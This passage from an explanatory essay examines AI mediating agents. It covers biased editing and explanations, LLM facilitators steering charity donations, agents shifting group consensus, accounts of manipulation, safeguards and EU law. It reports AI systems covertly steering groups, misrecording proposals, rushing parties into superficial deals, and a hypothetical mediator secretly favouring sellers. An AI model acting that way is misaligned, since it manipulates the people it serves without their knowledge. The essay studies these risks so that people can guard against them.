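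The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Grok may have treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream one to be challenged, in which case X could have caused the lean unintentionally. Asking a mediator to "question the usual assumptions" or "protect newcomers" could also produce a lean that nobody intended. The audit covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so it is weak evidence about Grok's explanations in general. Mediators can lean in either direction, since Gemma's edits favoured abortion and Grok's explanations favoured its opponents. Other people can find such a lean only if the platform publishes its prompt, as X did, or lets them test the feature.

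### A neutral facilitator and real money

A facilitator can steer a group even if it never argues for anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members divided a budget among three of the charities on their own, discussed it for five minutes and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

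The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and had three conditions. In one, the facilitator summarised the discussion. In another, it followed a set of principles, looking for problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement and asking questions about them. The third had no facilitator. The table gives results from the second study.

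| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

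The facilitators made no significant difference to consensus, but there was little room for improvement because the median group without a facilitator agreed completely by the end. Groups with a facilitator did give less to the Global Fund for Women. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and it compared nine charities under two facilitators, so any of 18 differences could have appeared by chance. But Parisi and colleagues report a p-value below .001 for this charity, which would still be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

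They suspect that the facilitators gave extra weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. In one discussion from the first study, Bear wanted to give 40% each to two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. The facilitator restated both ideas, and Bear said that 50% each would be fine too. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0, asked whether anyone wanted a "symbolic percentage" for the orphans, and collected everyone's consent, which left the orphans with nothing.

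Facilitators could repeat unusually generous proposals as well as low ones, so repetition alone doesn't explain why one charity lost money on average. It would explain the loss if most of the unusual proposals for that charity were low. In a group without a facilitator, one member called the women's charity "too vague" and at first gave it nothing. The group settled on giving it 20%, but it might have kept that member's split if a facilitator had repeated it.

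Facilitators can also record a proposal incorrectly. In another discussion, Swan asked for "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The facilitator, based on GPT-5 mini, entered 40 for the rainforest and announced that the group average for the rainforest, children and Sudan was 21/34/45. With the correct figures, it would have been 14/34/52. Time ran out four seconds after the announcement, before anyone could object. People can easily trust an average because it looks like simple arithmetic, even when it is wrong because of a mistake rather than bias.

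Participants in the second study still preferred having a facilitator. Many wrote that it made the discussion more inclusive, and nobody who preferred having none gave inclusion as a reason. But participants' shares of the conversation didn't become more equal, and people wrote slightly fewer messages when an AI was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", though it appears only in the written comments. Ratings of feeling heard didn't rise.

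They also report that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered. But the surveys contained no question about trust, so it is safer to conclude that people liked a process that steered them. A company that judged its facilitator by user satisfaction would therefore have missed the steering. If people did trust the process more, that would be the most worrying result, because it would mean that they lower their guard when they most need it.

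### Agents as ordinary members

Agents can influence a group without editing anything or leading the discussion. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents into groups of 24 as ordinary members. All members described the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random. Both partners wrote a description, then saw each other's and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew whether their partner was a person.

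The researchers measured consensus by how similar the descriptions were in the last round. They also compared how far people and agents had moved towards each other's original wording.

| Agents in the group | People | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but possibly by chance |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
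| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | People |

When there were only a few agents, they followed the people's style and seemed to help the group agree. With eight or twelve agents, the group had two competing styles and agreed less. With 18, it agreed again, but on the agents' style. The group with three agents ended up using words like "rabbit" and "sit" in its descriptions, while the one with 18 used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The score for comparisons to real things dropped from 0.80 to 0.05 out of 1. Chen and colleagues point out that descriptions without such comparisons are harder for a newcomer to pick up.

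No agent tried to persuade anyone. They all ran on the same model, so they described the figure in similar ways from the start, and they changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds. People met one partner after another, so the agents' style looked to them like the group's style. With a smaller model that couldn't keep its wording steady, eight agents had less influence and the group reached a consensus of 0.73.

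Afterwards, participants looked at some of their exchanges again and guessed which partners had been AI. In groups with up to 12 agents, they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 18, they were more willing to adopt descriptions they thought an AI had written. Yet they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did, which suggests that they conformed without being convinced.

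The results appear to rest on one group for each number of agents, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. Different people might have produced a different pattern, and the points at which the pattern changes may depend on the model, which was an older version of Qwen. People also had nothing at stake in matching a stranger's description of a shape, and traders with money at risk would probably resist more.

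The mechanism could still matter for delegates. On Habermolt, the opinions that agents wrote from memory already tended to sound alike. If most traders sent agents running on the same model, those agents could frame the debate in the same way, even if each represented its principal faithfully.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Most of the influence people have on each other is harmless. A trader who changes their mind after reading a good argument has no reason to complain. Philosophers disagree about what makes some influence manipulative, and two accounts are especially relevant to mediating agents.

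One account of manipulation holds that it bypasses people's reason. A seller who gives the buyer evidence about the product appeals to reason, but a seller who plays on the buyer's guilt tries to bypass it. Critics reply that manipulation often depends on people's reasoning. For example, a politician might fill his speeches with biblical references so that religious voters will think he shares their faith. The voters draw a sensible conclusion from the speeches, and his plan would fail if they didn't.

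The rival account defines manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) applies this account to online services, where it defines manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Such manipulation may cost people money, but the paper considers the loss of autonomy the deeper harm. The obvious objection is that some manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and making it clear that a friendship will end unless the other person gives in, tactics whose victims usually know what is happening to them.

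The two accounts lead to different verdicts on a biased writing assistant. The writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues read each suggestion and decided whether they agreed, so the assistant hardly bypassed their reason, though it did determine which ideas they reasoned about. The case for calling it manipulation looks clearer on the hidden-influence account, because most people didn't notice the bias. But in the 2026 experiments, people's attitudes shifted even when they were warned about it. Either the influence was no longer hidden, and disclosure removed the manipulation without making the influence weaker, or it was still hidden because people couldn't feel it working. The second reading seems better, because a trader who knows that a tool is biased still can't tell which of their own ideas came from it.

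When an AI edits people's posts, its influence is hidden but doesn't bypass readers' reason. They reason normally, but from false information, because they take the AI's version for the author's opinion. The facilitators in the charity study fit the bypassing account better, because a split that has been repeated three times can seem like the natural answer even though nobody has given a reason for it. Members could see every message, but the influence was still partly hidden because they couldn't compare their decision with the one they would have made alone.

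The tangram game fits neither account well. Adopting a common description was a sensible way to match the next partner, so nothing bypassed people's reason. People didn't know who was an agent, but no one exploited a weakness. Both accounts would fit better if a company filled a political forum with agents to create the same pressure, because majority support for a political view is no reason to think it is right.

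Whether this influence counts as manipulation may depend on intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Robert Noggle's view that a manipulator influences people intentionally. Susser and colleagues' talk of "targeting" also suggests an aim. If manipulation must be intentional, an assistant instructed to favour sellers is a tool of manipulation, and so is a remediator that secretly works for a higher price. Gemma's slant on feminism is not, because nobody meant to produce it. The traders might reasonably care less about this distinction than philosophers do, because their rule on returns would be the same whether or not anyone intended the influence.

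Even if the lean was unintended, once a company has measured how its assistant shifts posts about returns, leaving the assistant as it is becomes a decision. The company may have a decent excuse, since the remedy that worked for Röttger and colleagues made the text less popular. But if it keeps the lean because users like the writing, and doesn't tell them, it is knowingly influencing them in a way they can't see.

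## Keeping the decision with the people

A final vote or signature is weak evidence that people made a decision themselves. The forum traders would still vote on the rule even if a writing assistant had slanted their whole debate. It also matters whether people had real alternatives, chose their own words and knew whom they were dealing with.

### What people can lose

The most obvious risk is that people lose control over the outcome, and there is some evidence that this happens. The facilitators in the charity experiment seem to have changed how groups divided real money. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators. One described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties anchored on it, and the talks stalled. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a proposal can affect people who are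 free to reject it.

The evidence that people lose control over their own words is stronger. The SADAS headset sent 25 rewrites that the speakers never checked. People who wrote with a biased assistant approved every sentence but still tended to write about the topics it raised.

People also often can't tell who is speaking. Liv's friends didn't know whether Borges had asked for a message, and chat partners were poor at guessing who had used suggested replies. It is less clear how much harm this does.

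People may lose skill in handling conflict if agents mediate for them, but so far this is mostly a fear. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) warns that if agents deliberate in people's place, society will lose the benefits of dialogue, but it offers no measurements. The worry is plausible, since a seller who never has to phrase a refusal gets no practice at it. An agent could also teach people, as CIRANO was meant to. To find out which happens, researchers would have to let people use an editing agent for months and then watch them handle a dispute without it, but most experiments with mediating agents last less than an hour.

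### Safeguards and how they fail

The person who installs an agent has agreed to it, but the agent also reads the messages of the other person in the conversation, who often hasn't. Asking everyone for consent protects people who didn't choose the agent, but only if they know what they are agreeing to and can realistically refuse. The friend who accepted Liv didn't realise that Borges's storage could keep her baby's photo. If the marketplace handles refunds only through its AI mediator, a buyer who needs a working lens by Saturday will click "agree". Consent means more if people can choose a human instead, without extra cost or delay. An agent that changes roles, for example from editor to mediator, should ask again.

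Disclosure lets people know who is speaking. Its main weakness is that senders have a reason to avoid it, because recipients trust them less when a message carries an AI label. It also does little to prevent steering, since writers who knew about an assistant's bias still moved towards the position it favoured.

Showing the original beside the rewrite lets authors choose their own words. Whether the recipient should also see both depends on whether the author approved the rewrite. If the seller has read and approved the calmer version, the angry draft is private. If the agent changed the message without asking, the buyer should at least be able to open the original, because it is the only version the seller wrote. In both cases, people may stop comparing the versions after the first few messages. The comparison also can't reveal a topic that the author would have raised without the agent.

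If people can refuse any proposal, nobody can force a deal on them, but refusing can reveal information or attract blame. Suppose the mediator proposes 30 dollars and announces that the buyer has accepted. The seller now knows that the buyer would settle for 30 and can hold out for 20, while a seller who refuses for good reasons looks like the obstacle. It is better for the mediator to collect both answers privately and announce only whether there is a deal. A buyer who said yes and hears "no deal" will still know that the seller refused, but the seller who refused learns nothing about the buyer's answer.

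Confidential private sessions let people say what they can't say in front of an opponent. Thirteen of the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed hold them, partly because parties can then make admissions without losing face. An AI mediator's proposals can reveal these secrets. To guard against this, one program could talk to each party and give a second program, which writes the proposals, only the facts that the party has agreed to release. The second program will miss some good trades as a result, and the company that runs the system may still be able to read everything.

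Tests before release are the best protection against steering, because users can rarely detect it themselves. A tester can have the assistant edit posts from both sides of a debate and measure the average shift. Suppose the shifts vary from post to post with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

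*n* = (2.8 × 0.15 / *δ*)² posts

Detecting an average shift of 0.03 takes 196 posts. But among easily persuaded traders, a shift of that size moved the whole group 4.7 times as far as a single edit. To keep the group's final shift below 0.02, the company would have to detect an average shift of about 0.0042, which takes 10,000 posts. A large platform can easily check that many.

Such tests cover only the topics somebody thought to include. They also go out of date whenever the company changes the model or the prompt. A single guideline was enough to tilt Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. Testing a facilitator takes more work, because its influence depends on how a live group reacts.

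### A human signature on an AI's draft

The remaining safeguard is a person who reviews what the AI produces. The AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division launched in September 2025, relies on this heavily. An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, decides the dispute. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), a case proceeds as follows if all the parties opt in:

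1. The claimant uploads documents and legal authorities, and the AI writes descriptions of them that users can edit. The respondent then files its answer.
2. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom the parties can object.
3. The AI summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
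5. The AI drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and makes it final.

In May 2026 the service covered two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, with claims of up to $25,000. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier awards. Its early tests suggest that the service costs 35% to 45% less and takes 20% to 25% less time than ordinary arbitration on documents. Critics worry that arbitrators will rely too much on the AI's analysis.

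We can't tell whether arbitrators are really checking the drafts from the savings, or even from how often they change a draft. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts reach the wrong result and the arbitrators correct two of them. They change 2% of the drafts, and eight wrong awards go out. If only two drafts were wrong and the arbitrators corrected both, they would also change 2%. The AAA could tell these situations apart by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many the arbitrators find.

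People in the chat-room experiment and on Habermolt rarely changed what an AI had written for them, which suggests that arbitrators may rarely change AI drafts either. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because an arbitrator is a professional with a duty to get the case right. But the arbitrator first learns about the case from the AI's summary and then reads a finished argument for one result. Requiring arbitrators to write down a provisional result before they see the draft would help, although it would use up some of the savings.

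The parties' check of the summary is probably a stronger safeguard, because each side knows its own case and has a reason to complain about omissions. But that check ends before the AI starts its legal analysis, and by joining, the parties have given up the right to reject the result. In mediation they keep that right to the end, so at least two people with something at stake read the terms before they take effect. A marketplace that added a human reviewer to its AI mediator but made the proposals binding would move the decision from the buyer and seller to the reviewer.

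### What mediators say an agent would need

The mediators in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues had 13.6 years of experience on average. Sixteen worked in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the mediators, sixteen in all, were interested in an agent that supported the session without taking over. Ten wanted live notes and suggested questions, and eight wanted help with drafting agreements, which one mediator said could take seven hours.

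Sophie, a divorce mediator, and Owen disagreed about whether an AI should give advice. Sophie wanted it to tell parties their chances outside mediation, because people often overestimate their case and a mediator can't tell them so. Owen accepted that an AI might suggest options but insisted that only the parties could decide. The AI could meet both wishes by giving a range, with its reasons, only when a party asked. A single figure on a shared screen is more likely to anchor the parties.

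The researchers then imagined three agents based on the mediators' cases and looked for problems. Nobody has built or tested these agents, so the results are arguments rather than empirical findings.

The first agent would help mediators agree on a plan and privately warn them when they strayed from it. The researchers drew on a dispute between Central American and Armenian students, in which a junior mediator chatted with the Central American students in Spanish slang. This built rapport, but he also began to judge what the students said, and the Armenian students withdrew. An agent that enforced the plan would have flagged the slang, whether it was a mistake or a useful improvisation. The agent would therefore need a way to come back into agreement with the mediators when the situation changed, without making more work for them.

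The second agent would display everyone's positions and the zone where they might agree. Business mediators reported that some lawyers try to derail talks. If such a lawyer made an absurd demand, the display would show it as a genuine limit and the zone would shrink. The mediator could leave the demand in the display, or remove it and appear to take sides, but in both cases the agent would have reduced the mediator's already limited authority.

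The third agent would screen cases for domestic violence and stop the mediation if the risk seemed too high. Ana, another divorce mediator, has clients who knowingly give up legal advantages to leave a violent marriage quickly. Stopping the mediation would take that choice from them, but continuing could help an abuser pressure a victim. An agent may also misjudge the danger, because a practised abuser can seem calm while a frightened victim seems confused. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest giving agents narrower tasks, such as finding evidence of coercion in a transcript, and leaving the judgement to the mediator.

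The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* also protect the parties' self-determination, which covers the choice of mediator, the design of the process and the freedom to withdraw, as well as the outcome. A mediator must not undermine it to get higher settlement rates or fees. A mediator who can't stay impartial must withdraw, and the duty of confidentiality forbids even indirect disclosure of what was said in private sessions.

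The rule on settlement rates is especially relevant to software because, as Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out, an agent whose maker earns money per agreement may favour quick deals. Some of the agents in ProMediConv did rush parties into superficial agreements. The rule on indirect disclosure would forbid many clever trades unless the parties had first released the facts behind them. The standards address human mediators, so a company would have to build them into its system, for example by having the agent hand the case to a person when it can't treat both sides fairly.

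Human mediators sometimes influence the outcome too. One of those interviewed persuaded a husband to accept fairer terms when he wanted to leave his wife with nowhere to live. Many people would approve, but an agent with the same freedom could impose its maker's idea of fairness on thousands of couples.

### The law in December 2026

The most detailed rules come from the European Union (2024), whose AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties but are not binding. The table applies the duties to the main kinds of mediating agent.

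| Agent | Must the other person learn that an AI is involved? | Must the text carry a machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor whose author reviews and sends each message | No | Only if the edit changes the meaning, style or intent |
| Editor that rewrites and sends messages without asking | Probably, because no person has reviewed them | Only if the edit changes the meaning, style or intent |
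| Third-party mediator or facilitator | Yes, by the first interaction | Yes |
| Delegate | Yes, and also for whom it acts | Yes, unless only other agents read the text |

Correcting the camera seller's spelling or translating the message requires no mark. Changing "Not a cent" to "I'd rather not" does require one, because it changes the meaning. But the buyer would need a detection tool to find the mark, so an editor can still legally soften a refusal without the buyer noticing.

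The notice about an AI mediator has to be clear. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that a website's services use AI. The European Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings such as complaints handling, and the system must say it is an AI when asked. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

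A separate rule covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. Organisations that use these systems must inform the people concerned, and the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education. An agent that looks for anger only in typed words is not covered, because the words are not biometric data.

Some mediating agents will also count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital limits the second group to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An AI that drafts an arbitration award would almost certainly qualify in the EU, and a mediator that cites laws and recommends a settlement based on them probably would. A mediator that only looks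 for trades between the parties' stated priorities may not, since it doesn't apply the law. This is odd, because such a mediator is more likely to overlook a right that one party doesn't know about.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't normally take an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies systems by their intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow. Under the draft, the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't cover a system that writes decisions for judges in small claims. Tools that serve only one party, such as a lawyer's drafting assistant, fall outside the high-risk category, so most delegates should too.

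Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an AI mediator has to identify itself but doesn't have to meet these duties.

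Some US states have their own rules. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, which took effect in 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. It could apply to a delegate that poses as a human seller, but it doesn't apply to an editor, because the user still runs the account and sends the messages.

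### Does European law reach steering?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law is unlikely to prevent the kind of slant they measured. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document and evaluate them, but it does not clearly require them to check whether the models nudge people's texts in one direction. Its high-risk category for influencing elections covers only systems intended for that purpose. Its duty to label AI-written text applies to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for text under human editorial control. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to civic discourse, but courts might not count a slight slant as such a risk.

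They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied when the amendments took effect in July 2026. Most of their argument still holds, because it concerns what the rules cover. The Commission's draft also supports their point about elections, since it classifies systems by the purpose the provider defines.

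A more serious gap in the argument is the Act's ban on manipulation, which the amendments left unchanged. For the ban to apply, four things have to be true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
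- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

If the marketplace secretly told its "neutral" mediator to favour sellers and to assure buyers that low offers are fair, this could well meet the first three conditions. The fourth is doubtful if each buyer loses 30 dollars, but much less doubtful if the same mediator handles evictions. Gemma's slant probably fails the first condition, because nobody designed it to manipulate anyone, and it would be hard to show that a small change in a post caused significant harm. The ban therefore covers some deliberate steering but not the accidental kind that Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

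The marking rule may help a little more than they suggest. To leave an edited post unmarked, a company has to claim that the edit didn't materially change its meaning, style or intent. Measurements like theirs could show that the claim is false. But the mark would tell readers only that an AI had changed the text, not in which direction.

EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices also prohibits misleading people about the main characteristics of a service, as the European Commission notes. A company that advertises a mediator as impartial while instructing it to favour sellers could break those rules even if no buyer suffers significant harm.

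The argument is too pessimistic about deliberate deception but largely right about unintended bias. The largest platforms may have to look for such bias when they assess risks to civic discourse. A smaller marketplace has no clear duty to test its writing assistant for bias, so it may never find out that the assistant favours sellers.
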